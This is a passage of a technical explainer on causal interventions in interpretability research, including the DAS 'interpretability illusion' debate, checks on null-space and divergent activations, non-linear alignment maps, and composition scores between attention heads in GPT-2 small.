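The direction learned in the residual stream does not have a large null-space part, but showing this requires choosing which later components to consider. Together, the later heads can read all 768 dimensions of the stream after layer 8, so no direction there is in the null space of every later component. Makelov and colleagues therefore considered only the query matrices of the three name movers. These matrices read a 192-dimensional subspace, and the learned direction's projection onto it has 91% of the direction's full length. For a random direction, this would be about 50%.

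They also derived a direction for the position signal without DAS. At the final token, each name mover gives one attention score to the correct name and one to the repeated name. The gradient of the difference between these scores with respect to the stream is the direction that most efficiently shifts attention from one name to the other. They averaged this gradient over many prompts and the three heads. The averaged gradient was similar to the direction DAS had learned, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Replacing the stream's component along the averaged gradient gave an FLDD of 111.5%.

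This is strong evidence because DAS uses only the model's predictions, while the gradient uses only the name movers' attention. Makelov and colleagues also found that, on normal prompts, only the S-inhibition heads' contributions along the learned direction depended on the order of the names. (Merullo and colleagues controlled the same signal through a singular direction of one S-inhibition head's weights.) However, the learned direction has a higher FLDD than the whole stream, so the other dimensions probably oppose it slightly. Makelov and colleagues suggest that the learned direction outperforms the gradient direction because it can also influence other heads, such as the backup name movers.

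The residual stream also has a structural advantage, because everything that earlier components write at the final token passes through it, so the usual signal can't bypass a swap made there. When the swap is made in the MLP, the signal bypasses it by staying in the residual stream, just as x stays in unit 3 of the small network.

### Swapping and editing facts

Makelov and colleagues repeated the test on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger model with 1.5 billion parameters. For 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, they trained a direction in one MLP layer at a time to make the model give the second fact's answer for the first. The swaps often succeeded, but the effect disappeared when they removed the direction's null-space part, and replacing the whole MLP activation did almost nothing.

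These swaps are closely related to ROME, a method by Meng and colleagues for rewriting a fact in a model's weights. ROME adds a matrix a bᵀ to an MLP's output matrix W_out, where b is the direction it reads and a the direction it writes. If u_base and u_source are the neuron activations for the two facts, a swap along v changes the MLP's output by

a = [(u_source − u_base) · v] W_out v

Adding the matrix a bᵀ to the weights, with b chosen so that b · u_base = 1, causes the same change on the base prompt as the swap. If a swap works, then a weight edit works too. This could explain Hase and colleagues' finding that ROME could rewrite facts even in layers that didn't seem to store them. A successful edit is therefore no better evidence of where a fact is stored than a successful swap.

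### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) agree that such directions will be common in MLP layers but deny that they are illusions. Geiger, the lead author of the original DAS paper, also co-authored the 2024 conference version of Makelov and colleagues' paper.

Their main argument turns the null-space test on the small network's plainly correct direction, (0, 0, 1), which is unit 3. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the null space consists of everything at right angles to that vector, and the direction splits into two parts:

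(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)

The first part is in the null space. With x = 1 and x' = 5, swapping along the full direction gives 5. When Wu and colleagues swap along the second part alone, they get 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. Only a fifth of the effect remains, so by this test the correct direction would count as illusory.

The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the second part at its reduced length of 0.45. The swap formula requires a direction of length 1, and the original code rescales the part to that length. Rescaling removes the drop, although Wu and colleagues, who mention it in a footnote, say it would make the drop even larger. The rescaled direction is (0, 2, 1)/√5, and swapping along it changes the hidden units to (1, 1.6, 1.8), which gives 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. The correct direction therefore passes the test as Makelov and colleagues ran it.

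Rescaling doesn't fully fix the test. The network has only one output, so every direction's part outside the null space points along (0, 2, 1), and the mixed direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 passes as well. To separate the two directions, we have to treat units 1 and 2 as a separate component, which unit 3 bypasses as the residual stream bypasses an MLP. The null space of that component is unit 1, so the remaining part of the mixed direction is unit 2, and swapping unit 2 leaves the output at 1. The test therefore works only once we have chosen the component's boundary.

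Wu and colleagues argue more broadly that it is normal for activations to vary in a null space. As inputs change, the small network's activations move along the line (x, 0, x), which need not be perpendicular to the null space of the output weights. They see the mixed direction as one of two valid descriptions of how the network copies its input, much as x appears more than once in x − x + x.

They also object to the evidence from GPT-2 small. The model gets about 92% of the prompts right, and they consider an interchange accuracy of 4.2% a failure to find the variable. Their own experiments with Alpaca reached about 85%. When they repeated the IOI search, they got about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP activations, which is close to the original results.

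They argue that FLDD can hide this failure because it is a ratio. If the swap lowers the model's probability for the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the FLDD is about 50%, but the model still chooses the same name. For factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer, and there is no evidence that it would work for any other fact.

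### How much of each argument holds

The original authors had already conceded that the labels in the small network are arbitrary. If we describe the same hidden layer with three rotated axes, the roles change places:

| Axis | Value on input x | Output weight | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 0.71x | 1.41 | Carries x to the output |
| (−1, 1, −2)/√6 | −1.22x | 0 | Disconnected |
| (−1, 1, 1)/√3 | 0 | 1.73 | Dormant |

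Unit 3 is now a mixture of a disconnected direction and a dormant one. Makelov and colleagues reply that a similar rotation in GPT-2 small would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the architecture. They add that heads and MLPs have usually been found to do different kinds of work. This is a reasonable basis for the distinction, but calling the result an "illusion" then depends on treating components as meaningful units.

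They also acknowledge that the MLP may instead hold two position signals that cancel out. In the small network with x = 1 and x' = 5, swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises the output by 4 and swapping along (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers it by 4, so swapping both has no effect. Experiments on outputs can't rule out such a pair. But the explanation is unattractive because the random MLP would need to contain the same pair, even though its weights were never trained.

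Wu and colleagues' own results weaken the complaint about 4.2%. When they searched the heads of layer 8 one at a time, every head scored 0%, including the layer's two S-inhibition heads, 8.6 and 8.10. Those two scored less than 20% together, and all twelve heads together scored about 48%. If 4% means that the MLP holds nothing relevant, then 0% should mean the same for head 8.6. Four heads share the position signal, so a single component can matter a great deal even if intervening on it alone doesn't change the model's choice.

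The arithmetic in the example with probabilities near one half is correct, but the example doesn't resemble the IOI data. With an average logit difference of about 3.3, the model gives the correct name about 27 times the probability of the incorrect one. An FLDD of 46.7% reduces that ratio to roughly 6, a substantial change for one direction in one layer. It still makes sense to report both measures, since neither is informative enough alone.

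Wu and colleagues have a stronger argument about factual recall. Forty directions, each fitted to a single pair, show that a swap can change a fact, but they are little evidence of what DAS finds when it trains on many examples. The IOI experiment doesn't have this weakness because its test sentences were new, though Makelov and colleagues did find that DAS overfits when they trained it on only two names.

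The conference version states the claim as a hypothesis: in some trained transformers, swapping along a direction in an MLP strongly shifts the prediction, and the shift is much smaller without the null-space part. The IOI results support that, whatever we call the phenomenon. They don't show that DAS is generally unreliable, since it also found the stream direction that the name movers read. But they do show that a successful swap is insufficient evidence that the model normally uses the subspace. A careful study now runs several further checks:

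- Search the residual stream first, where the normal signal can't bypass the swap.
- Replace the whole component and larger subspaces that contain the learned one, using pairs of inputs that differ only in the variable. A loss of the effect suggests that the swap separated parts which normally change together.
- Remove the null-space part, rescale what remains to length 1, and repeat the swap.
- Find out which earlier components write along the direction on normal inputs, and whether the later ones read it.
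- Run the same search on a component with random weights.
- Test on new names and templates, and report changes in the logits as well as in the answers.

### Activations the model never produces

Activations hardly vary along a dormant direction on normal inputs, so a swap that changes the value along it must create an activation the model doesn't normally produce. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call such activations divergent and ask how often interventions create them.

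Simple geometry suggests that activations outside the model's normal range are hard to avoid. Suppose the normal activations fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes, only a box aligned with the axes avoids this problem for every swap of coordinates.

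They then measured divergence for three common interventions in language models. One adds the average difference between two groups of activations, another replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and the third is Boundless DAS on Alpaca's price task. They calculated how far the altered activations would have to move, on average, to match natural ones. In all three cases, this distance was greater than the distance between two sets of natural activations, even for interventions that changed behaviour as intended.

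Divergence doesn't make a result wrong. If an altered activation differs from a natural one only in the null space of everything that follows, the output is the same. Grant and colleagues consider this harmless for claims about the computation as a whole, but it may not be harmless for claims about individual steps within it. They give a small example of a more serious case, with four inputs, three ReLU units and a score that adds up the units. A positive score means class A. The natural activations are:

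| Class | Inputs | ReLU units | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) and unit values of (0, 0, 0.5). The positive score makes the intervention look successful, but it comes entirely from the third unit, which is inactive on every natural input. When Grant and colleagues moved the altered activation back to the region that class A naturally occupies, this unit became inactive again and the intervention no longer changed the class.

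An intervention may also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues added a third class to the network and a context value that favours it. With the third unit active, the network chose the new class once the context value exceeded 0.75, although normally no value below 1 would have that effect. An experimenter who tested only lower values would have missed this side effect.

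To reduce divergence, they add a second term to the DAS loss. For each swap, they take natural activations in which the causal model's variables already have the values that the swap should produce, and average them to get a target. The extra term penalises the distance between the patched activation and this target:

total loss = DAS loss + ε × ½ (‖patched − target‖² − cosine similarity of patched and target)

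The weight ε sets how much the distance matters. On Alpaca's price task, small values of ε reduced the divergence without lowering the IIA. The term needs a natural example of every combination of variable values that a swap can create. The existing dataset contained few such examples, so Grant and colleagues had to generate one for each swap.

Another version uses only the distance to the target, measured within the learned subspaces, and ignores the model's answers. On artificial data with ten classes, it cut the divergence along the relevant dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99%. Subspaces trained this way on one group of classes also worked better on another. Across 30 training runs, divergence during training accounted for 73% of the variation in IIA on the classes left out of training. The correlation is strong, but it comes from a small classifier whose two relevant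 dimensions were built in by the experimenters.

Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller distance from natural activations doesn't rule out a hidden pathway, and the three-unit network from Makelov and colleagues is an example. Its natural activations all have the form (x, 0, x). Swapping the correct unit gives (1, 0, 5), which is 2.83 from the nearest natural activation. Swapping the mixed direction, which works through a pathway the network doesn't use, gives (3, 2, 1), which is only 2.45 away.

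## What a successful intervention leaves undecided

Even if a swap changes a model's answers exactly as the causal model predicts and passes the null-space checks, the model may not use the variable at that site. A flexible search may have created the variable rather than found it in the model. The subspace may also hold a different quantity that usually agrees with the one the researcher named, or information that the model never uses.

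### Two accounts of one circuit

Even a tiny circuit can fit more than one account of how it works. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe such a circuit in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. It solves the shapes task, where the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The circuit stores whether the left pair matches and what the final answer is. It doesn't store whether the right pair matches, but we can infer this because the right pair matches if the two stored values agree.

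An experimenter can therefore intervene on a variable that the circuit has no separate place for. If both pairs match, the circuit stores "true" for the left value and "true" for the answer. These translate into the relations "left matches" and "right matches". If the experimenter changes the second relation to "doesn't match" and translates back, the left value stays "true" and the answer becomes "false". An account with both relations as variables predicts this result, and every other swap succeeds as well.

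*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared two accounts of small networks trained to judge three pairs of vectors. The correct answer was "true" if the middle pair and at least one outer pair matched. In the first account, the network checks whether the left and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and right pairs both match, then whether either condition holds. In the second, it checks whether the middle pair matches and, separately, whether any outer pair does. With rotations, the second account had the higher IIA, especially in later layers, where the first account's IIA fell towards 50%. With a flexible non-linear translation, both accounts had almost perfect IIA. The paper also cites work by Méloux and colleagues, who found that several algorithms can fit one network and that one algorithm can fit several of its subspaces.

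### A map that can match anything

DAS uses a rotation to translate activations into coordinates that it can swap. The same procedure works with any invertible function φ, which researchers call an alignment map:

act_patched = φ⁻¹(coordinates 1 to k of φ(act_source), remaining coordinates of φ(act_base))

Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task fits any network that meets five conditions:

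- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and units for the algorithm's variables, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works by treating φ as a lookup table. Take the sums 17 + 25, which has a carry, and 30 + 47, which doesn't. Since their activations differ, φ can give each activation its own serial number and write that number in every coordinate. The researcher then declares that the first coordinate holds the carry, with 1 meaning "carry" and 2 meaning "no carry":

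| Case | Coordinates under φ | Required answer |
|---|---|---|
| 17 + 25 | (1, 1) | 42 |
| 30 + 47 | (2, 2) | 77 |
| 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47 | (2, 1) | 32 |
| 30 + 47 with the carry from 17 + 25 | (1, 2) | 87 |

No real input has the coordinates (2, 1) or (1, 2), so φ⁻¹ can return any unused activation for them that makes the network answer 32 in one case and 87 in the other. The third condition guarantees that such activations exist, and some are always unused because the inputs are countable while activation space is continuous. The swap then succeeds every time, even if the network computes nothing like a carry at that site, because the map contains all the information about what a carry does.

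Such a map exists in theory, but a researcher has to find it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues tried to learn one with neural networks whose layers can be reversed exactly. On the shapes task, rotations had given a familiar pattern, with relations easy to find in early layers and hard to find in the last. With the non-linear maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex maps reached more than 80% IIA even in untrained networks.

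They also tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on IOI. The variable was whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned, and the models only had to choose between the two names. The non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% in randomly initialized models of every size. These models can't do the task, so they don't meet the theorem's last condition. That condition matters when the base and source are the same input, because the swap then changes nothing and the network's original answer has to be right. Swaps between different inputs can succeed without it.

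As the largest model trained, a map with eight layers was nearly perfect at every stage, but maps with one or two layers became perfect only later. Rotations came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy on the task. This suggests that training makes the variable easier to extract, which a single score from a powerful map would not show. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be, a problem they call the non-linear representation dilemma. The same difficulty came up in an older debate about probes, which are models trained to predict a property from activations, because a powerful probe can itself learn to compute the property.

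### What a linear map rules out

A linear map can't work as a lookup table, because what it does to a set of directions that span the space determines what it does everywhere. With a rotation, the patched activation is always the base plus the source's difference from the base within the subspace, so the researcher can't send it to whichever activation happens to give the right answer. Whether the swap succeeds depends on how the network responds to that mixture.

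Allowing only linear maps also distinguishes the two accounts of the small circuit. If "true" is 1 and "false" is −1, the right pair's relation is the product of the two stored values, and no linear map computes a product. A researcher limited to linear maps would find the left relation and the answer, but not the right relation.

In return, the researcher has to assume that the network stores the variable in a linear subspace. Geiger, Harding and Icard consider this plausible because later parts of a system can easily read linearly encoded information. As an exception, they cite small recurrent networks that store a symbol as a vector's direction and the symbol's position in a sequence as the vector's size. No rotation puts those two variables in separate coordinates. In 2025 they knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, though some features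 need more than one dimension.

This makes linear maps a sensible default, but their results aren't conclusive. In the Pythia experiments, rotations sometimes reached a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task. The original DAS experiments on random weights also showed that rotations can fit by chance more easily in wide networks.

### Testing the map on new inputs

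Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem. They grant that a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, but they deny that every such match explains the network's behaviour. Researchers observe only a sample of what a model does, so a good explanation should help them predict what it will do on other inputs or after more training.

In Alpaca's price task, for example, if the model compares an amount with a lower and an upper bound, the same account should hold when the prices are in Turkish lira. A lookup table fitted to dollar prices would have no entries for lira, so it could not predict the model's answers. Geiger and colleagues cite results by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models behave on such variants.

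Sutter and colleagues ran a test of this kind. In their main IOI experiments, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When they used separate sets of names for training and testing, they could no longer find an alignment in the untrained 410-million-parameter model, even with complex maps. The earlier perfect score in that model had therefore depended on names from the training sentences. In the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the rotation still did reasonably well.

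Testing on new inputs doesn't always reveal when the map, rather than the network, is doing the computation. In the shapes task every shape is a random vector, so the test shapes were new too, and the untrained networks still scored above 80%. Most likely, the map had learned a general rule for comparing shapes. An experimenter can measure how much of the task the map can learn alone by running the same search on a network with random weights, then subtract that score from the trained network's. Tests on new names or currencies are still needed to check whether the map has memorised its examples.

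*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), a study of language models that uses DAS, takes similar precautions. It restricts the map to a linear subspace and counts only the margin over random subspaces and simpler swaps that don't depend on the proposed mechanism. It also tests whether a subspace learned on one type of case works on another. Such transfer is better evidence than a higher score on the original type, because the training objective doesn't reward transfer.

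Researchers still can't tell from this how flexible a map should be, and Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the right restriction to vary with the system and the task. But this approach does let researchers test predictions that could fail, instead of arguing about which maps are natural.

### A subspace with the wrong name

A swap can work on new inputs through a simple linear map and still transfer something other than the variable the researcher intended. Earlier examples are the supposed "entailment" variable in BERT and the supposed carry in Llama.

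*Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* (ICML 2026) reports a case where the difference matters a great deal. The task was to judge whether an equation, such as 17 + 25 = 42, is correct. In three instruction-tuned language models, DAS found a subspace for "arithmetic truth". Intervening on it could correct wrong judgements, which seems to show that the models represent whether an equation is true.

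The researchers then trained two probes on the subspace and tested them on new samples. The probe for whether the arithmetic was correct did no better than chance, while the probe for the answer the model was about to give was right every time. The researchers conclude that the subspace encodes a bias towards one answer, not whether the equation is true.

Such a subspace could pass the original test. Suppose the model wrongly rejects 17 + 25 = 42, and the source is an equation it rightly accepts. Copying the model's upcoming "yes" answer from the source corrects the mistake just as well as copying the fact that the source equation is true. The two candidate variables have the same value on every input the model judges correctly, so swaps between such inputs can't distinguish them.

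If the model's answers had usually been right on the new samples, the truth probe could have beaten chance by detecting the model's answer. It didn't beat chance, so together the two probe results imply that answers and truth were almost unrelated in those samples, and that the subspace held no further information about truth that the probe could find. This is strong evidence against the original name, but it comes from samples on which the models did badly, and it doesn't rule out a representation of truth elsewhere.

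Geiger, Harding and Icard set out three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and it can get the property wrong. The third condition allows for mistakes, so a model that misjudges a few hard sums might still have a subspace that represents truth, just as a slightly inaccurate thermometer still represents temperature. But the "truth" subspace fails the first condition, because its value was unrelated to whether the arithmetic was correct.

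Prompting the models to reason step by step corrected their judgements without involving the subspace. So although intervening on the subspace was enough to change the answer, the models did not need the subspace to reach the right one.

To check whether a variable is named correctly, a researcher needs inputs on which the candidate variables have different values, which here are the equations the model misjudges. If the source is a false equation that the model accepts, patching in a variable for truth should make the base answer "incorrect", while patching in a variable for the model's upcoming answer should make it "correct". MIB excludes such inputs to keep its scores fair, but this also removes the evidence that would distinguish truth from the model's answer.

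Reversing the question would also distinguish a subspace that holds the model's judgement of whether an equation is true from one that only favours the word "yes". If the prompt asks "Is this equation wrong?", the judgement that the equation is true should lead to "no". Intervening on the first kind of subspace should then have the opposite effect on the answer than it had with the original question, while intervening on the second should have the same effect.

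### Information the model doesn't use

The truth subspace affected the answer but contained the wrong information. Activations can also contain the right information without the model depending on it. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) studied this in small transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer. The models learned to continue sequences of nested brackets such as ([{}]), in which each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open.

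Such a model might track several quantities, including depth (the number of brackets currently open) and the distance between two brackets in the tree that the nesting forms. But to choose the right closing bracket, it only needs to know which bracket was opened last. Sharma and colleagues decoded all three. In four harder versions of the task, with up to 40 types of bracket and nesting up to 18 deep, a linear probe explained between 71% and 89% of the variation in depth.

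They then removed the probes' directions from the residual stream. Separately, they stopped the second layer's head from attending to the matching opening bracket. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The results for distance and random directions come from the basic task, and the others from the harder versions.

| Intervention | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Remove the depth direction | 0 |
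| Remove two distance directions | 0 |
| Remove two random directions | −19.7 |
| Block attention to the matching bracket | −96.7 |
| Block attention to a random token | −1.4 |

The comparison with random directions is informative because the stream has only 64 dimensions, and removing two random directions usually damages something the model uses. Removing the two best directions for distance damaged nothing. Removing eight directions lost 1.5 points when they were the best ones for distance and 48.5 when they were random. The comparison with a random token is less informative, because the head gives over 98% of its attention to the matching bracket, so intervening on another token would have little effect on it.

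The model may still use depth or distance. When Sharma and colleagues removed the probes' directions from the head's queries and keys instead, attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.78 with eight directions and by 0.89 with 32. The probes read the stream after the last layer. If the first removal also took place there, the head had already found the matching bracket, which would explain why the removal had so little effect. The result for queries and keys also needs a random baseline, given how much damage random directions did in the stream.

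A removal test can miss a variable that the model uses if the experimenter removes it in the wrong place. For example, a probe could read the type of the last-opened bracket from the residual stream with perfect accuracy, and the model clearly depends on this information, but removing the probe's direction had far less effect than blocking the attention link.

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSearch*, found a similar gap with a different kind of intervention. They trained a model with 3 million parameters on an arithmetic puzzle that requires searching and backtracking, and could decode from its activations whether its reasoning was on the right track. They also used probing, averaging and direct optimisation to find directions for altering the activations, but none of these directions consistently improved the reasoning.

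To control for this gap, the experimenter removes the information before it reaches the components thought to read it, and compares the damage with that from removing random subspaces of the same size. If there is no damage, the experimenter should also test those components directly, as with the queries and keys, and check that no backup component has compensated.

### Joining an unused direction to a working one

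*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that DAS can be misled by information the model doesn't use, even though DAS changes the output. In the paper's hypothetical example, a language model matches verbs to singular and plural subjects in the normal way. The model's activations also reflect whether the subject is a man or a woman, which has no bearing on the verb. A search can still make gender appear to control the verb by using one direction to read gender and another to change the verb.

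Two coordinates are enough to show how. Let g be −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". Let s be −3 for any singular subject, and suppose that the verb becomes plural when s is above 0. The base "The man next to the counter" has (g, s) = (−1, −3), and the source "The woman next to the counter" has (1, −3). Swapping along a single direction can raise s by at most 1, to −2, so the verb stays singular. But a linear map that also stretches and skews the space can use these coordinates:

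z1 = g

z2 = s − 3g

The base becomes (−1, 0) and the source becomes (1, −6). Copying z1 into the base gives (1, 0), and converting back gives g = 1 and s = 0 + 3 × 1 = 3. The verb is now plural, so the swap supports the false account that women take plural verbs. A rotation could do the same if the two genders were further apart. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that both kinds of map can succeed in this way under certain conditions, which are stricter for rotations.

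They found such a map in Pythia-1B, and then looked for a less artificial case. No rotation had located the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, although the model gets over 99% of two-digit sums right. They then allowed the map to stretch and skew just two coordinates after the rotation. Swapping one of these coordinates could change the tens digit as a carry should, which by the usual standard meant that they had found the carry variable.

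Further tests suggest that the researchers had not found the carry. When they removed the two-dimensional subspace, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before and about the same after removing random subspaces. Backup components could have hidden some of the damage. But the researchers could also use the same kind of map to make the supposed carry shift answers by amounts other than ten, which a real carry never does.

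They also moved activations to different points in the two-dimensional subspace and recorded the output at each. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but moving activations along it did not change the answer. The answer rose or fell by ten only when activations moved along the perpendicular diagonal. By contrast, for subject number, a variable that the model does use, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce matching verbs.

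Mapping the outputs this way is a useful control because it tests whether natural inputs differ along the direction that changes the answer. The null-space test may not catch the problem, since the model may use the gender direction for something else, such as choosing "he" or "she". Measuring the distance from natural activations, as Grant and colleagues do, may not catch it either, because a swap that pushes "The man" towards a plural verb can produce an activation close to those the model normally produces for "The men".

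## Reading channels between heads from the weights

DAS chooses directions by their effect on the model's answers, so it can combine an unused direction with one the model uses. Researchers can avoid this by first searching the weights for directions that one head writes and a later head reads, which doesn't require running the model. They can then intervene on those directions to test whether the model uses them.

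### The composition score

Let W1 be the OV matrix of an earlier head, and W2 a matrix with which a later head reads the stream. Their product, W1 W2, describes the direct route between the two heads and ignores every component in between. Elhage and colleagues measure the strength of this route with the composition score:

C = ‖W1 W2‖ / (‖W1‖ ‖W2‖)

The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries or, equivalently, of its squared singular values. Dividing by the two norms prevents heads from scoring high just because their weights are large. The score is 0 if everything the earlier head writes lies in the null space of W2. It reaches 1 only if each matrix has a single nonzero singular value and the earlier head writes exactly the direction that the later one reads.

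W2 is the later head's QK matrix for query composition, the transpose of that matrix for key composition, and the later head's OV matrix for value composition.

Elhage and colleagues first applied the score to a two-layer transformer without MLPs, subtracting the score expected for random matrices of the same shape. The clearest link was key composition between a previous-token head in the first layer and the induction heads in the second. Because of a bug in their code, the original diagram showed a related quantity that responds strongly to induction and filters out most other composition. The corrected diagram still shows this link, along with others. For example, two of the induction heads also use the output of a head that attends to the last several tokens.

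The score is much less informative in GPT-2 small. Merullo and colleagues calculated it for pairs of heads that researchers had already found to be connected in the IOI circuit, such as S-inhibition head 7.9 and name mover 9.9. These pairs didn't reliably score higher than pairs that included a random head.

### How a narrow link disappears in a whole head

A formula that Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, derives for the squared score shows how this can happen:

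C² = Σ q_k p_l cos² θ_kl, summed over all pairs of directions k and l

Here q_k is output direction k's share of the sum of the earlier head's squared singular values, and p_l is the same share for input direction l of the later head's matrix. The angle between the two directions is θ_kl. Each set of shares adds up to 1, so C² is a weighted average of cos² θ_kl, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

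Suppose each head has 64 directions with equal shares. Each of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of directions then has a weight of 1/4,096. If one output direction coincides with one input direction and all other pairs are at right angles, C² is 1/4,096 and C is 1/64, or about 0.016. Two randomly oriented heads in GPT-2 small would typically score about 0.036, so heads with a perfect one-dimensional link can score lower than heads with no special link.

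Merullo and colleagues solve this by splitting the earlier head's OV matrix with SVD and scoring each of its 64 pieces separately. For piece k, with input direction u_k, singular value σ_k and output direction v_k, the score is

C_k = ‖σ_k u_k v_kᵀ W2‖ / (σ_k ‖W2‖) = ‖v_kᵀ W2‖ / ‖W2‖

In the example, the piece that writes the shared direction scores 1/8, or 0.125, and the other 63 pieces score 0. The table shows a more realistic case, in which the remaining directions overlap about as much as random ones would:

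| Matrix scored | No shared direction | One shared direction |
|---|---|---|
| Whole head | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| Piece that writes the shared direction | 0.036 | 0.125 |
| Any other piece | 0.036 | 0.036 |

The shared direction raises the whole head's score by about 8%, which would be hard to notice among thousands of pairs of heads, but it more than triples the score of the right piece.

The singular value σ_k cancels out of the formula, so C_k measures how well the later head reads a direction, but not how strongly the earlier head writes along it. The whole-head score gives the most weight to directions with large singular values, a bias that Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) criticise in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*. The cancellation removes part of this bias, but the later head's singular values still affect the result.

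Whether the earlier head writes anything there also depends on the prompt. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) treats a head as a gated channel. Information passes between two tokens when they activate a matching pair of query and key directions in the QK matrix and an input direction of the OV matrix, and the singular values for these directions are all large enough. The composition score uses only the earlier head's OV matrix, so it leaves out the query-key part of this condition for that head.

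SVD also computes the directions from the earlier head alone. If the later head read a direction halfway between two of them, both pieces would score about 0.09 in the example, and a one-dimensional channel would look two-dimensional.

### The pieces that stand out

Merullo and colleagues number the pieces of each head from zero, in order of decreasing singular value, so 8.6.2 is the third piece of head 8.6. To study query composition, they looked at the links from the four S-inhibition heads to name mover 9.9, and they report that choosing a different name mover makes little difference.

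Piece 8.6.2 scored 5 standard deviations above the average for the pieces of head 8.6. If the scores followed a bell curve, the highest of 64 would typically be only about 2.4 standard deviations above the average. The other S-inhibition heads also had a dominant piece, such as 7.9.6 in head 7.9 and 8.10.1 in head 8.10. None of these three pieces has the largest singular value in its head, so a researcher who looked only at the strongest piece of each head would have missed them.

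For value composition, Merullo and colleagues examined how duplicate-token head 3.0 passes information to the S-inhibition heads. Two pieces of that head, 3.0.1 and 3.0.2, scored far higher with 7.9.6 than the rest. To find out what these pieces carry, they ran the model on long sequences of random tokens with some repeats inserted. The outputs along these two directions separated repeated tokens from new ones quite well, as we would expect if they signal that a token has occurred before.

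The method found nothing clear for key composition. In the test case, the link from previous-token head 4.11 to induction head 5.5, no piece of 4.11 stood out. But the link does show up in whole-head scores. According to Wang, 4.11 has the highest key-composition score with every induction head in GPT-2 small. Yamagiwa and colleagues, whose measure compares the heads' subspaces and ignores singular values, also find strong links from 4.11 to induction heads.

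The likely reason is that this channel is wide. An S-inhibition head can use a single number to signal which of two names a name mover should avoid. A previous-token head has to pass on which of about 50,000 tokens came before, and one or two directions can't hold that. If all 64 output directions in the example coincided with the later head's 64 input directions, the whole head would score 0.125 and so would every piece. The whole-head score would make the link obvious, but no piece would stand out. So splitting a head can hide a wide channel, even though it helps to find narrow ones.

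A head may also use more directions to compute its attention scores than to pass on the result. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) applies SVD to the QK matrix of head 8.6 and finds that about six pieces consistently produce its attention scores across 256 prompts. The same head sends its signal to head 9.9 mainly through one piece of its OV matrix.

### Deleting pieces

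A high score shows only that one head could affect another. To test whether the model uses the channels, Merullo and colleagues defined an inhibition score for the IOI task. This is the attention that head 9.9 gives to the correct name ("Mary") minus the attention it gives to the first mention of the repeated name ("John"). The inhibition score is 1 if all the attention goes to "Mary" and −1 if it all goes to the first "John". In the intact model it averages about 0.7.

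They deleted one piece at a time by setting its singular value to zero, then split the altered OV matrix back into value and output matrices and ran the model. Deleting the piece with the highest composition score generally lowered the inhibition score by 7–14%, but deleting the top piece of head 7.3 had little effect.

These modest losses are unsurprising, since four heads contribute to the inhibition and each edit affects only one of them. In a more demanding test, the researchers kept only the top-scoring piece of each S-inhibition head and deleted the other 63. The inhibition score fell from about 0.7 to 0.3, so 4 of the 256 pieces preserved more than two fifths of it. When they instead kept the piece with the largest singular value in each head, the score was only 0.04.

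The comparison is good evidence that the composition score picks out pieces that matter for this task. More than half of the effect is still missing, so the 252 deleted pieces must also contribute.

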